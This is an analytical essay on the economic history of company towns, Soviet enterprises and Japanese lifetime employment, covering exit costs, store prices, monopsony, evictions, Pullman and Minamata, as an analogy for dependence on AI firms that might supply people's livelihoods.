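# What company towns reveal about AI firms that supply people's whole livelihood

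## What does it mean for one organisation to supply a whole livelihood?

If AI comes to do most work, a few AI developers could end up supplying most of what people live on, as income, services or both. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes how this dependence might begin, with AI taking many people's jobs and leaving those with little savings unable to support themselves. The question is how much power this would give the developers over the people who relied on them, and what could limit that power.

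Employers have held comparable positions before. The best-documented are the firms that ran American company towns, Soviet industrial enterprises, and the large Japanese companies that offered staff a job until retirement. Their workers depended on one organisation for much more than a wage.

### The historical employers

A company town was a settlement where one firm employed the residents and ran the place. Lawrence Boyd, in the encyclopedia article *The Company Town* (2003), describes firms that sold goods to their workers, hired the police, collected the garbage, dispensed justice, and answered or failed to answer complaints. The best-known towns belonged to coal companies, though steel and railroad-car makers had them too. Mines often opened in remote areas, where the operator had to build houses before anyone could work. The United States Coal Commission, a federal inquiry, found in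 the early 1920s that 65 to 80 percent of miners in Southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in company towns. In most of the Midwest, which was more settled, the share was 10 to 20 percent. The towns declined once cars and highways let miners live away from the mine.

Soviet industrial enterprises looked after their workers "from the cradle to the grave" (Kuraishi, 1996), with housing, kindergartens, hospitals and even hotels on the Black Sea. In Russia in 1990–91, as the Soviet Union was ending, 79 percent of enterprises provided or subsidised childcare and 71 percent had a health facility, according to World Bank survey figures in Galbithink's *Data on Russian Enterprises' Provision of Social Benefits*. Much of this provision continued after the Soviet Union ended. *Restructuring of Enterprise Social Assets in Russia* (Freinkman and Starodubrovskaya, 1996) reports that only about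 5 percent of the 420 industrial firms the World Bank surveyed in the summer of 1994 provided no social services.

In Japan, the main thing firms offered was the job itself. Under lifetime employment, a firm promised not to lay off its regular workers and they promised not to quit, usually without putting it in writing. The promise ran from the end of schooling to mandatory retirement, and Country Studies, a reference site, lists benefits that came with it, including housing subsidies, insurance, recreational facilities, bonuses and pensions. The practice grew out of company welfare schemes of the 1920s and 1930s and flourished in large firms during the boom of the 1960s. It covered women less often than men, and temporary workers hardly at all. The term is also an exaggeration, since very few Japanese workers stay with one firm for their entire working lives, as Kambayashi and Kato (2026)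 note in *Long-term Employment in Japan*. For this reason, they add, researchers now study the more modest claim that many stay for ten or fifteen years.

### Bundling, exit and voice

Here, "provider" means an organisation that a person relies on for income, essential services or both. An essential service is one that a person needs in order to take a normal part in economic and social life. All of these employers were providers by this definition, and an AI firm in the same position would be one too.

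These employers practised bundling. They supplied several necessities through one relationship, so a person who lost one lost them all. A miner who fell out with the company could lose his job, his house and his credit at the store in the same week, whereas someone who buys food, housing and medical care from separate sellers can lose one without losing the others. Bundling also tends to keep people where they are. *Enterprise restructuring and social benefits*, a study based on surveys of firms after the Soviet collapse, found that benefits were still largely specific to the firm, which kept workers attached to their employers.

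Bundling often comes with payment in kind, which is pay in goods, housing, services or store credit instead of money. Unlike money, which workers can spend anywhere, a place in the company kindergarten is useful only to those who stay. Payment in kind can still be a good bargain, as when a coal company built houses in an empty valley where workers could not have bought any.

Monopsony differs from bundling, though people often confuse the two. It is a labour market in which one employer faces little competition for workers and can therefore hold wages down. The only hospital in a region may have this power over nurses without owning any houses. Conversely, a coal company might own every building in its town and still compete for miners with the company in the next valley.

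How badly a provider can treat someone who relies on it depends on that person's outside option and exit cost. The outside option is the best life the person could have with another provider or with none, living perhaps on savings, family land or public benefits. The exit cost is everything the person loses or must pay to leave. A poor outside option and a high exit cost both keep people in place, but they call for different remedies. A new employer nearby improves the outside option, while a rule that gives departing workers three months to find another house lowers the exit cost.

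People can respond to a bad provider by leaving or by trying to improve it from within. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice. Exit is the usual response in markets, where dissatisfied customers can buy elsewhere without explaining why. Voice is closer to politics, and includes complaints, strikes, votes and lawsuits. People can use both, and Hirschman saw that being able to leave can either strengthen voice or weaken it. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave, but where leaving is easy, many people who would have complained leave instead. Boyd reports the economic historian Price Fishback's view that American coal miners protected themselves in both ways, by quitting for better mines and by joining unions and striking.

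### A condition for staying

A simple inequality captures the position of someone who is deciding whether to leave. Let V_in be the value of life with the present provider, V_out the value of the outside option, and C the exit cost, all measured in the same units, such as money per month. The person stays as long as

V_in ≥ V_out − C

Rearranging the terms gives the amount by which the provider can worsen the person's position before that person goes:

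V_in − V_out + C

Suppose a miner earns 100 a month and could earn 95 at another mine, but moving there would cost him 180 in fares, lost days and new furniture. Spread over a year, that cost is 15 a month, so moving would leave him with 80. The company can therefore make him worse off by up to 20 a month without giving him a reason to leave. It could do this through lower wages, higher rent, higher food prices or more dangerous work.

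Only 5 of that 20 comes from his present job being better than the alternative. The other 15 comes from the cost of leaving, which ordinary competition does not easily remove. If a rival mine matched his present wage of 100, the company could still cut his wage by 15 without losing him. To make him leave at his present wage, the rival would have to offer more than 115. If he expects to stay at the new mine for two years instead of one, the 180 comes to 7.50 a month, and the company's room to worsen his terms shrinks from 20 to 12.50.

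A second miner might also earn 100 a month and be able to move for free, but the best job he could move to pays only 80. The company can make him worse off by the same 20. Cheap transport would help the first miner a great deal, but the second needs better jobs within reach. Boyd's comparison of coalfields suggested that miners moved between mines in the same district but not between districts. For many of them, V_out was therefore probably whatever the neighbouring mines paid, and better conditions in Illinois did little for a man in West Virginia.

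Tied housing raises C. This is a home that a worker may occupy only while employed by its owner, and Boyd found that leases in coal towns usually allowed the company to end them at five days' notice. A miner who quit therefore had to find a house as well as a job, and to find it within the week. He might pay for lodgings, store or sell the furniture, and send his family to relatives. Suppose that this adds 10 a month to the cost of leaving. C rises from 15 to 25, and the company's room for worse terms rises from 20 to 30, although his wage and the wage at the other mine are exactly what they were. (The comfort of the house itself belongs in V_in. C includes only what he loses by having to give it up in a hurry, and counting the house in both places would exaggerate his dependence.)

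Store credit can have a similar effect. Many coal companies issued scrip, which was credit at the company store, as an advance on wages and deducted it on payday. A miner who still owes the store when he quits must repay the debt at once. Even a miner with no debt may have little cash for the journey if he has taken much of his pay in groceries. If store credit adds another 5 to C, bringing it to 30, the company could push him down to the equivalent of 65 a month. These figures are invented, and the real figure for store credit was probably small in most coal towns, since Fishback found that companies seldom carried a miner's debt for more than two weeks.

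The calculation gives the most a provider could take away, and the provider may have good reasons to take much less. A mine that needs new workers must attract people who have not yet moved in and can still go elsewhere without losing anything, and they hear how it treats the workers it already has. A large figure also doesn't mean that anyone is being mistreated. If the company gave the first miner a better house at the same rent, he would be better off but also more dependent, because V_in would rise and so would the amount that the company could later take away.

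### What dependence makes possible

The most obvious use of this power is to impose worse terms, through lower pay, higher prices, or poorer services for the same money. Such terms are also the easiest to look for in historical records, because the records include figures for wages, rents and store prices.

The same quantity determines how much control the company has over the miner's conduct. Dismissal would take the first miner from 100 a month down to 80, once he had found other work and paid for the move, so the company can use the threat of dismissal to extract concessions worth up to 20 a month. If he values the right to attend union meetings at 12, he will give up the meetings to keep his place, and the company could still cut his terms by 8. But if the company had already pushed his wage down to 80, the threat would not work, because he would lose nothing by being dismissed. A provider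 that wants obedience therefore has a reason to keep its terms fairly generous, so low rents and good schools are weak evidence that it leaves people free. A study of prices alone could miss much of the effect of dependence.

Even a fair, kind provider that never abuses its power can leave people badly exposed if it fails. If the mine closes, V_in disappears, and the outside option usually gets worse too, because several hundred neighbours are now applying for the same jobs. Suppose the best wage the miner can find falls from 95 to 70. After the cost of moving, he is left with the equivalent of 55 a month, well below the 80 he would have had if the company had squeezed him as hard as it could. Bundling makes this worse, since the clinic and the store may shut along with the mine.

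The historical employers differ on all three counts. Historians of the coal towns have long argued about prices and pay, but companies also used their leases to evict strikers. Russian enterprises ran most of their social services on a non-profit basis, so overcharging was seldom the main complaint. Freinkman and Starodubrovskaya were more concerned that users had little protection against arbitrary decisions by managers, and that services would disappear when enterprises ran short of money. In Japan, Kambayashi and Kato estimate that about 80 percent of college-educated men in their thirties and early forties who had at least five years with a firm were still there ten years later. Such a man had less reason than a coal miner to fear eviction or a dishonest store, but if he moved in mid-career he could lose pay and standing that he might not recover elsewhere.

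## Did company towns overcharge and underpay their workers?

Merle Travis's 1946 song "Sixteen Tons", which Tennessee Ernie Ford made famous, is about a coal miner who sinks further into debt and owes his soul to the company store. A film excerpt in *Company Stores*, from the online West Virginia encyclopedia e-WV, presents a similar story as fact. According to the excerpt, companies paid miners in scrip, often charged them far too much, and became bankers to those who couldn't pay.

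The records support some parts of this account better than others, and even the sixteen tons are doubtful. *Coal Miners and Their Communities in Southern Appalachia, 1925-1941* (Coleman, 2001) puts an average day's work in the 1920s at eight or nine tons. Sixteen was an initiation feat for newcomers, and older miners slacked off to let them load that much.

### The store, scrip and payday

The company store sold almost everything a family needed, including furniture and mining tools. It often housed the payroll window too, so miners collected their pay where they spent much of it. On payday the company subtracted the scrip a miner had already drawn, in metal tokens or paper, along with rent, electricity, fuel and doctor's fees, and gave him the rest in cash. He also had to buy his own blasting powder and lamp oil and pay a blacksmith to sharpen his tools. Coleman reports that pay envelopes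 often held a few pennies or nothing.

A miner with an empty pay envelope was not necessarily in debt, because deductions for his family's food, fuel and housing had already used most of the month's pay. Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?*, examined the accounts of the Stonega Coke and Coal Company, where customers made 85 to 97 percent of their store purchases with coupons or on account. Prices were the same in scrip as in cash, so customers had little reason to wait for payday. According to Boyd, most miners across the coalfields had no more than 60 percent of their pay deducted for scrip. Coleman mentions a Virginia company whose customers' outstanding debts averaged only 2 percent of sales between 1910 and 1947.

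Miners who sold their scrip to get cash before payday lost part of its value. In West Virginia in 1908, saloons and independent shopkeepers bought scrip for 65 to 85 percent of its face value. Fishback notes that miners often sold it to pay for services the company did not offer. Most companies prohibited the trade.

Some miners carried debts from one job to the next. A printed form from the 1880s, *Contract Between a Miner and a Store*, authorised a shop to collect a miner's debt from his present employer "or any other party employing me". A miner who signed it could have moved to another mine, but he would still have owed the debt.

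### What the store charged

Store prices mattered most where company towns were common, as in Southern Appalachia and the Rockies. Half the miners in Pennsylvania and a quarter in Ohio also lived in company towns.

Early reports suggested that companies overcharged their workers. The 1910 census of mines found that many companies spent more on mining than they earned from it, and stayed in business by selling goods and services to their workers. Three years later, Lawrence Lynch reported in the *Political Science Quarterly* that companies sold black powder to miners at an average markup of 62 percent. But a markup compares a price with the seller's cost, not with what a miner would have paid at another shop.

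The United States Coal Commission made that comparison in 1922. Company stores charged 4.2 percent more than independent stores in the same districts in southern West Virginia, and 7 percent more in Alabama. Independent stores in remote valleys may be expensive too, so the commission's comparison of mining districts with nearby cities also matters. Prices were about 9 percent higher in the New River district of West Virginia than in Charleston, and about 5 percent higher in the Kanawha district. In the other districts it surveyed, prices were the same as in the nearest city or lower.

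Food took about 45 percent of a family's budget in southern West Virginia. A 4.2 percent premium on food would therefore have cost the family a little under 2 percent of its spending, and the full 9 percent gap with Charleston would have cost it a little under 4 percent. Some of that gap came from transport costs. Fishback cites the commission's finding that freight accounted for about half the difference in the price of flour and 22 percent of the difference for oats.

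These numbers are small, but they come from a period when miners had more choice than before. Boyd notes that some companies had once required workers to buy at the store, though this had mostly ended by the 1920s, and that mine owners sometimes kept peddlers and delivery wagons out of town. By then, according to e-WV's article on the stores, companies could no longer stop independent shops from delivering and had to persuade customers to buy from them. The evidence from before the First World War is thinner. Federal investigators who visited the coalfields then recorded their impressions of store prices but no figures. At Stonega, store profits fell from between 10 and 15 percent of sales in 1910–15 to about 6 percent in 1916–29, which is consistent with growing competition, although profits can fall for other reasons.

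### Why competition between mines mattered

Fishback's main argument is that even the only store in a valley could have little power over prices, because its customers were also the company's workers. Miners choosing between jobs cared about what their pay would buy. If a mine raised its store's food prices enough to cost a family three dollars more a month, it would have to raise monthly wages by about three dollars or lose men to mines with cheaper stores. The company's power over prices therefore depended on how easily its miners could move.

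There is good evidence that employers had to consider store prices, rents and living conditions as well as wages to attract workers. During one upturn, the nonunion operator Jairus Collins attracted workers by cutting store prices "to the bone". Companies with unusually good sanitation, such as flush toilets, paid about 3.4 percent less, which suggests that miners accepted lower wages in return for better living conditions. *The Rise and Fall of Company Towns* (Singh, 2023) reports Fishback's finding that workers demanded roughly a dollar more in monthly wages for each extra dollar of rent.

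Fishback also explains why miners might have preferred to rent. A miner who owned a house beside an isolated mine would have been tied to the only local employer, and he could have lost his savings if the mine closed. Miners who rented from the company could be evicted, but they could also leave without first having to sell a house.

Miners often left their jobs. According to figures from Fishback's 1998 survey of American labour markets, quoted in the blog post *Unfettered*, the number of workers leaving coal mines in 1921 was about 115 percent of the average workforce. The figure can exceed 100 because a mine may fill the same job several times in a year. The turnover rate was close to that of manufacturing firms with fewer than a thousand workers in 1913–14. Fishback also found that between 16 and 37 percent of the new men whose journeys Stonega arranged from 1910 to 1923 left without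 doing any work, many to join another mine.

However, high turnover is weaker evidence of competition than it looks. Carlston (2023) points out in *Life Ain't Fair for a Miner's Son* that an employer can choose to pay badly and replace the many workers who leave. Workers still lose something when they leave, particularly if their house comes with the job. A mine could therefore have high turnover and still underpay its workers.

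Competition also weakened in a slump, when other mines were not hiring. Fishback found that conditions varied with the tightness of the labour market. He noted that a company might exploit a downturn by raising store prices before it cut pay, because miners could compare wages more easily than the prices of dozens of goods.

### Why miners were poorer where company towns were common

Boyd instead compared whole coalfields, which the Coal Commission had declined to do because it considered miners' lives too different from region to region. Boyd found that close to 90 percent of the items in the Commission's price lists appeared in more than one district, and used them to build a common index of food prices. Food prices were as much as 15 percent lower in districts with few company towns, such as those in Illinois and Ohio. Adjusted for prices, incomes in a district like Illinois were about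 70 percent higher than in districts where company towns were common.

Most of that difference came from money incomes rather than store prices. If food in Illinois was the full 15 percent cheaper, the lower prices alone would have made a given income worth about 18 percent more. For the difference to reach 70 percent, money incomes must also have been about 45 percent higher. The 18 percent probably overstates the effect of prices, because Boyd had figures only for food, which took less than half of a miner's budget.

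The coalfields also differed in union strength. After a strike in 1897–98, Illinois operators negotiated wages with miners every January, while much of West Virginia remained nonunion. The economist William Boal, interviewed in Marketplace's *In a company town, how much power does the company have?* (2024), said that in certain periods a union miner could earn 30 to 40 percent more than a nonunion one. A premium of that size would account for most of the 45 percent. Illinois was also more settled, so miners there probably had a better chance of finding other work.

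If southern miners were as mobile as Fishback believed, it is puzzling that more of them did not move to Illinois. Boyd argued that they moved within districts but seldom between them. Fishback replied to similar claims by pointing to substantial movement in and out of coal mining. Another possibility, given the union premium, is that high wages in Illinois attracted more men than the mines there would hire. A miner from West Virginia could then have been free to go but unable to find a job when he arrived.

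Subtracting the union premium would understate the effect of company towns on wages, because owning the town helped some employers keep unions out, partly by letting them evict organisers. Fishback doubts that this was the main reason companies built towns, since strikes were common everywhere and many coal areas had little company housing. But a town built because a mine was remote could still help the company resist a union later. To the extent that it did, the town kept wages low, even if its store charged fair prices.

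### How far mines could hold down wages

A more direct test is how many workers a mine would lose if it paid less. An employer with monopsony power can hold wages down by hiring fewer people. Suppose a mine employs ten men at 100 a month and must offer 102 to attract an eleventh. If everyone gets the same wage, hiring him costs 102 plus a raise of 2 for each of the other ten, or 122 in total. The mine will hire him only if his work is worth at least 122, even though he would accept 102.

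The general rule uses the elasticity of labour supply, ε, which is the percentage of its workforce that an employer would lose by cutting wages 1 percent. If w is the wage and MRP is the value of what the last worker adds to output, an employer that sets wages to maximise profit will choose

(MRP − w) / w = 1 / ε

In the example, a 2 percent rise in the wage attracts 10 percent more men, so ε is 5 and the gap is about 20 percent of the wage. In a perfectly competitive market, any wage cut would eventually make every worker leave, and the gap would be zero.

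*Testing for Employer Monopsony in Turn-of-the-Century Coal Mining* (Boal 1995) estimated how strongly a mine's supply of workers responded to its wages, using county records of nonunion mining in West Virginia between 1897 and 1932. The study separated the immediate response from the long-run one, because workers need time to hear of other jobs and arrange to move. According to Boal and Ransom's summary in *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*, a mine that cut wages by 1 percent would have lost at least 2 percent of its workers in the same year and most of them in the long run.

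The formula gives a gap of 50 percent for the immediate elasticity of 2, but close to zero for the much larger long-run elasticity. An owner who expected to stay in business had to consider both, since a wage cut that saved money this year would leave the mine short of men later. Boal therefore took a weighted average. If the owner discounts future profits at 10 percent a year, the immediate response gets a weight of about one-eleventh, which reduces the gap from 50 percent to between 4 and 5 percent. Boal and Ransom put the reduction in wages at about 5 percent.

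This low figure depends on owners planning ahead. An owner who was about to abandon a worked-out seam, or who badly needed cash, had less reason to care whether miners left the following year and could have pushed wages down much further.

Boal attributes the miners' mobility partly to the railroads, which had to reach even remote mines to carry the coal and also ran passenger cars. In the New River Gorge, some mining towns were only a mile apart. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), which combines the results of many studies, concludes that modern firms could hold wages about 12 percent below the value of what workers produce. By this measure, the coal towns were more competitive than many workplaces today. Yet Ashenfelter, Card and colleagues observe in *Monopsony in the Labor Market* that, until fairly recently, economics textbooks treated monopsony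 as a theoretical curiosity or as limited to a handful of company towns.

The labor market for coal miners in Illinois in an earlier period looks less competitive. *Labor-Market Power, Deadweight Loss, and Technology Adoption* (Rubens 2022, revised 2025) uses state inspectors' reports on every bituminous coal mine in Illinois, at two-year intervals from 1884 to 1902. Forty-three percent of the towns in these records had only one coal firm. The average village was 6.6 miles from the next, the railroads serving most of them carried only freight, and a miner who wanted a new employer generally had to move house.

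Wages and employment alone could not show how much power these firms had, because a pleasant mine might attract many men at low pay. Rubens therefore used European coal prices, which changed the demand for miners without changing how much they liked working at a particular mine. When those prices rose, demand for Illinois coal rose too, especially at mines that shipped by rail. The resulting changes in pay and hiring implied that a mine needed to raise wages about 2.6 percent to attract 10 percent more skilled miners. If employers had set wages on their own, the value of a skilled miner's work would have exceeded his wage by 26 percent. Given the standard error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 50 percent.

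Employers did not set wages alone, however, so Rubens modelled pay as a bargain between the firm and its union, and estimated each side's bargaining power from wages, output and profits. On a scale from 0 (the union has all the power) to 1 (the employer has it all), the average firm scored 0.39. Multiplying the 26 percent by 0.39, an approximation Rubens also uses, gives a gap of about 10 percent.

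Rubens used the strike of 1897–98 to check the model. Miners walked out at a quarter of the state's mines, and wages rose at 92 percent of those. In the following years, output at the mines where the strike had raised pay grew about 41 percent relative to the others. This growth would make sense if employers had been limiting employment to keep wages low, whereas in a competitive market higher wages should lead firms to hire less. However, mines where strikes succeeded may have differed from the rest in other ways.

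How much miners gained from the job also depended heavily on bargaining power. In Rubens's simulation, a 5 percent increase in employers' bargaining power cut the workers' surplus (the wages they earned above what they could get elsewhere) by 22 percent. Employers' profits before the cost of machines rose 62 percent, and employers used 45 percent more coal-cutting machines because they could keep more of the profit from installing them.

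These results differ from Boal's partly because conditions in the two states differed. Rubens also does not separately estimate the long-run response, so a mine owner who looked further ahead might have held wages down less than the 26 percent figure implies. The Illinois mines did not pay for their workers' housing, so Rubens studied monopsony without much of the bundling found in West Virginia.

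It is also unclear which workers were most exposed to underpayment. Rubens found that unskilled pay hardly varied across Illinois and concluded that firms had power only over skilled miners, whose skills were of little use outside mining. Boyd (1993), in *The economics of the coal company town*, found nearly the opposite in West Virginia between 1901 and 1910. In counties where fewer firms controlled mining, trackmen earned less, but miners did not. The trackmen were apparently boys and young men, who may have found it harder to move away by themselves.

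### What fair prices leave open

The song was wrong about debt for most miners, and by the 1920s it was largely wrong about prices. The wage estimates of 5 percent for West Virginia and roughly 10 percent for Illinois are modest, though Carlston is right to call the matter still uncertain. These financial figures don't measure how far companies controlled what miners did.

Miners seem to have cared about more than the price of food. Boal told Marketplace that many union contracts included a clause allowing workers to shop wherever they pleased. He thinks the unions would not have demanded this unless people were very upset about pressure to use the company store. Some of that anger may have dated from years when prices were worse, but a miner could also resent being told where to shop when the store charged only 4 percent more.

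Competition for workers could even give an owner a stronger reason to control them. A nonunion mine that paid the going wage could not pay much less, but it would lose a great deal if a union raised wages by 30 or 40 percent. Keeping the union out could be worth far more to the owner than charging a few cents more for flour.

Moving to another mine also did little to protect miners from rules that all the mines shared. A miner whose store charged too much could look for a town with a cheaper one, but moving would not free him to join a union if every nonunion mine within reach dismissed union members.

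## What power did owning the town give a company over residents' lives?

Some mine operators wrote the rule against union members into the employment contract. *Labor Relations in the Fairmont, West Virginia, Bituminous Coal Field* (Emmet, 1924) reprints one such contract, in which the miner promised to leave the company's "employment and premises" before joining a union. If he lived in a company house, he would lose his home as well as his job by joining.

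### What tenants agreed to

Few employers who housed their workers used a written lease. The worker usually understood that the house went with the job, and when the job ended the company owed him no notice. *Housing by Employers in the United States*, a federal survey (Magnusson, 1920), also examined 57 written leases. Twenty-six allowed the company to end the tenancy with five days' notice or less, and eight of those required no notice. Thirteen required ten days, and only one required thirty. About half of the leases also ended the tenancy when the job ended, so the notice period gave those tenants little protection. The leases came from several industries, including coal, where five days' notice was usual.

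Five of the leases restricted visitors. One let the company forbid anyone except the tenant and the family living with him to cross its land. Another let it remove any "objectionable" person from the streets, even a tenant's guest. Boyd notes that some coal companies also reserved the right to enter the property and to make rules for the roads leading to it.

These terms were more powerful together. If a miner invited a union organiser to supper, the organiser would have to come by a company road, where a guard could turn him back as a trespasser. If he got through, the company could remove him from the house and evict the miner within the week.

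Lease terms could also bind people who had not signed the lease. One cotton mill rented only to households with at least three steady workers, so a family could lose its home if one of the three stopped work. Some employers told Magnusson that they rarely enforced the details of their leases, particularly the rules on upkeep. The clauses on notice and visitors mattered most during strikes.

### Why companies wanted to own the houses

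Companies owned housing partly to save money, according to Fishback, who is quoted in *Unfettered*. Suppose a house beside an isolated mine costs $8 a month to provide, but an independent landlord with no competitors charges $12. The mine would have to pay workers about $4 more a month to attract them, and that money would go to the landlord. By building the houses itself, the company avoided this expense and the trouble of dealing with a landlord. Fishback found that company rents were similar to or lower than those in many cities, which fits this account.

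Another reason he gives is that owning the houses let the company keep hiring during a strike, when strikers who stayed in them would have left it nowhere to put replacements. The Operators' Association of the Williamson Field (1921), which represented mines on the border of West Virginia and Kentucky, made the same point to a Senate subcommittee. It said houses were as much a part of mining as desks are of an office, and accused the union of telling strikers to stay in their houses so that the mines could not house other men.

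Few employers said they had built houses to control people. When Magnusson asked companies what housing had done for them, 180 companies listed 348 benefits. "Secured better class of workmen" came up 75 times and a more stable workforce 47 times, while only nine answers mentioned better control of labour. Some of those nine said housing helped to keep out agitators. Employers may have been reluctant to mention control to a government investigator. Even a company that built houses only to attract workers, however, could still evict them.

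### Eviction in the West Virginia mine wars

In the spring of 1920 the United Mine Workers sent organisers to Mingo County, West Virginia, where several thousand miners joined within two months. Operators began to dismiss them, Lane (1921) reported in *Civil War in West Virginia*. Armed men from the Baldwin-Felts Detective Agency evicted seven families from their houses at one company's camp. While the agents waited for a train in Matewan, an argument with the local police chief turned into a gunfight that killed seven agents, the mayor and two miners.

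The operators then turned to the courts. State law entitled tenants who paid rent weekly to a week's notice and those who paid monthly to a month's notice. In a test case against a miner named B. H. Young, union lawyers argued that he should get two weeks' notice because he paid rent every two weeks. The Wilhelmina Coal Company replied that he was a servant whose use of the house was part of his pay, and that he became a trespasser when his job ended. The local judge directed the jury to find for the company, and the state's highest court refused to review the case. Hundreds of miners left their houses, and many families spent months in tent colonies.

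The operators blamed the union for the violence. They told the Senate subcommittee that no more than twenty families had been evicted without a court judgment, and that none of them had resisted. By July 1921 the operators had found enough workers to bring output back to 96 percent of normal. The Senate committee held both sides responsible for the fighting, according to the news report *Kenyon Sets Up Code for Coal Industry*.

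Threatening eviction was more useful to a company than carrying it out. Shields (1922) observed this in *Two Hundred Tents for Miners' Families Evicted by Operators*, about a strike in Pennsylvania, where company leases gave tenants five days' notice instead of the usual thirty. A family that feared losing its home might give up the strike to keep it, but once the family had moved out and found shelter, the company had nothing more to take. The union weakened the threat by supplying tents, which made it easier for families to leave.

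Most of the evicted men in Shields's report moved in with miners who owned their homes. This complicates Fishback's case for renting, which Marginal Revolution's *In Defense of the Company Town* (2015) repeats. Renting made it easier to leave, but miners who wanted to stay and strike were safer if they owned their homes, and they could take in others who had been evicted.

Some companies also paid for the police. In Logan County, next to Mingo, the coal operators' association gave the sheriff $32,700 a year to pay 25 deputies. The deputies guarded company payrolls and collected rents, but they also beat union supporters and drove organisers out of the county. One miner, Wayne Curry, testified that deputies and a county official had arrested him five or six times and told him it was for talking about the union. A 1913 state law barred sheriffs from appointing deputies to guard private firms,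 but it set no penalty. The governor told Lane he knew of no way to stop the payments.

The 1913–14 strike in southern Colorado is the clearest evidence that miners objected to this control for its own sake. About 9,000 men walked out. Four of their seven demands were for rights that they said state law already gave them, including an eight-hour day and the freedom to choose their own store, lodgings and doctor. *Report on the Colorado Strike* (West, 1915), written for a federal commission, concluded that wages were a secondary issue. One witness described a father who lost his job for refusing to pay the company doctor after his family had called in their own. A former under-sheriff said he chose coroners' juries by asking the mine superintendent whom he wanted. In Huerfano County, coroners' juries blamed the mine in only one of their last 90 verdicts.

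When the strikers moved into tents, the company was no longer their landlord, but it still had influence over the Colorado National Guard, in which company guards had enlisted. The Guard fought the strikers at Ludlow on 20 April 1914 and burned their tent colony. West reported that guardsmen killed three unarmed prisoners and that thirteen women and children died in the fire. His report is openly hostile to the mine owners, but much of it rests on sworn testimony and the company's own letters.

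### Pullman's model town

George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, began building a town for his workers south of Chicago in 1880. It had paved streets, sewers, parks, a library and public halls. *The Strike at Pullman*, the company's account, says the rents set in 1881 were meant to return 6 percent on the money invested. In *Testimony before the U.S. Strike Commission*, Pullman said the town's purpose was to establish a great manufacturing business, and he did not present it as charity.

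Residents could not buy their homes, and the only bar was in the company hotel. The economist Richard Ely reported in *Harper's* in 1885 that the company could end a lease at ten days' notice. He called the arrangement "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism".

A depression began in 1893 and orders for cars fell. Between September 1893 and May 1894 the company cut wages by about 25 percent on average, according to the federal commission's findings in the Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890*. It did not cut managers' salaries or the rents. After a 25 percent wage cut, a worker who had spent 21 percent of his pay on rent would spend 28 percent.

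The United States Strike Commission's *Pullman's Palace Car Company* gives totals for the whole firm:

| Year ending 31 July | Wages | Dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | $7,223,719 | $2,520,000 |
| 1894 | $4,471,701 | $2,880,000 |

The wage bill fell by 38 percent while dividends rose by 14 percent. The wage bill fell more than pay rates did because it also reflects layoffs and nearly three months of the strike. The company held nearly $25 million in undivided profits, so it could have paid workers more or charged less rent for a time.

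Pullman replied that he had taken contracts at a loss to keep people employed. In a statement in the Illinois State Museum collection, he added that the homes had returned only 3.82 percent in each of the past two years, well below the original target, and that hundreds of them rented for $6 to $9 a month. The commission accepted that the company had taken work below cost, but thought it had done so mainly for its own benefit. It also found that rents were 20 to 25 percent higher than those for similar homes in Chicago and nearby towns, leaving aside the town's better sanitation and appearance. Both sides could have been right about the rents, since the company had spent heavily on parks and sewers that tenants might not have chosen to pay for.

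Workers joined the American Railway Union in large numbers in March 1894. In May a committee asked the company to restore wages or lower rents, and the company refused. Foremen laid off three committee members, which many workers took as a reprisal, and the strike began on 11 May. Railway workers elsewhere refused to handle Pullman cars until a federal injunction and troops broke the boycott in July. The company refused arbitration, and the Illinois State Museum extracts show that it afterwards required job applicants to leave the union.

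The Pullman Company made little effort to evict strikers or collect overdue rent, according to the National Park Service's *The Strike of 1894*, but owning workers' houses had still given it influence over them. The company maintained that workers were free to live elsewhere, and some did. However, the United States Strike Commission found that many rented in Pullman because they believed the company favoured its tenants when work was short. They were afraid of losing their jobs if they moved out, even though no rule required them to stay.

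### Minamata

In Minamata, a city in southern Japan, many of the people who suffered most from the chemical company Chisso's power did not work for it. Chisso opened a plant there in 1908, and its waste soon began damaging the local fishery. In 1926 the company paid the fishing cooperative 1,500 yen to give up complaints against it permanently.

According to Takamine's *A Social History of Minamata Disease*, cats in one fishing village were going mad and dying by 1954. In 1956 Hajime Hosokawa, the director of Chisso's own hospital, reported to the public health office that people had an unknown disease. In July 1959 researchers at Kumamoto University identified the cause as organic mercury, which people were eating in fish and shellfish. The researchers suspected that the mercury came from Chisso's plant.

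Hosokawa, the doctor best placed to trace the poison, worked for Chisso, the company releasing it. He had begun feeding its waste water to cats, and one developed the disease. Chisso kept the result secret, and the public learned what he knew only when he testified against the company years later, while ill with cancer.

That November, fishermen marched on the plant to demand that it stop releasing waste, and more than 100 people were injured in a clash with police. Within days, about 50 representatives of 28 local organisations asked the prefecture's governor not to stop the discharge. The organisations included the city assembly, the chamber of commerce, farmers' cooperatives and labour unions. The representatives said that Chisso supplied half of the city's tax revenue of about 180 million yen, and that even a temporary closure would affect all 50,000 residents.

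The petition left the fishing families almost alone. Some people with the disease even joined the campaign to keep the plant running. Takamine doubts that anyone would have signed if they had known about the cat experiment. Some might have, given how much of the city's income was at stake, but because Chisso kept the experiment secret, the signers could support the plant without admitting to themselves that it was poisoning their neighbours.

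At the end of 1959, Chisso agreed to pay patients compensation that it called "sympathy" money, including 300,000 yen to the family of each person who had died. It accepted no responsibility. In return, the patients gave up any further claims, even if the plant's waste later proved to be the cause of their illness. Chisso already had strong evidence that it was. The company went on releasing mercury until 1968, and a court held the agreement invalid in 1973.

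The national government's protection of the plant contributed to the delay, as did the city's dependence on it. When a health ministry committee confirmed in November 1959 that organic mercury caused the disease, the trade minister said it was too early to name Chisso as the source, and the subcommittee studying the disease had to disband. In 2004 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the national and prefectural governments should have restricted the discharge by the end of 1959.

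### Private government and the freedom to quit

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, so states are not the only governments. She calls a government private when those who must obey have no right to a say in its decisions or to an explanation of them. She argues that many American firms fit this description because they can dismiss workers for almost any reason, including what they say or do outside work.

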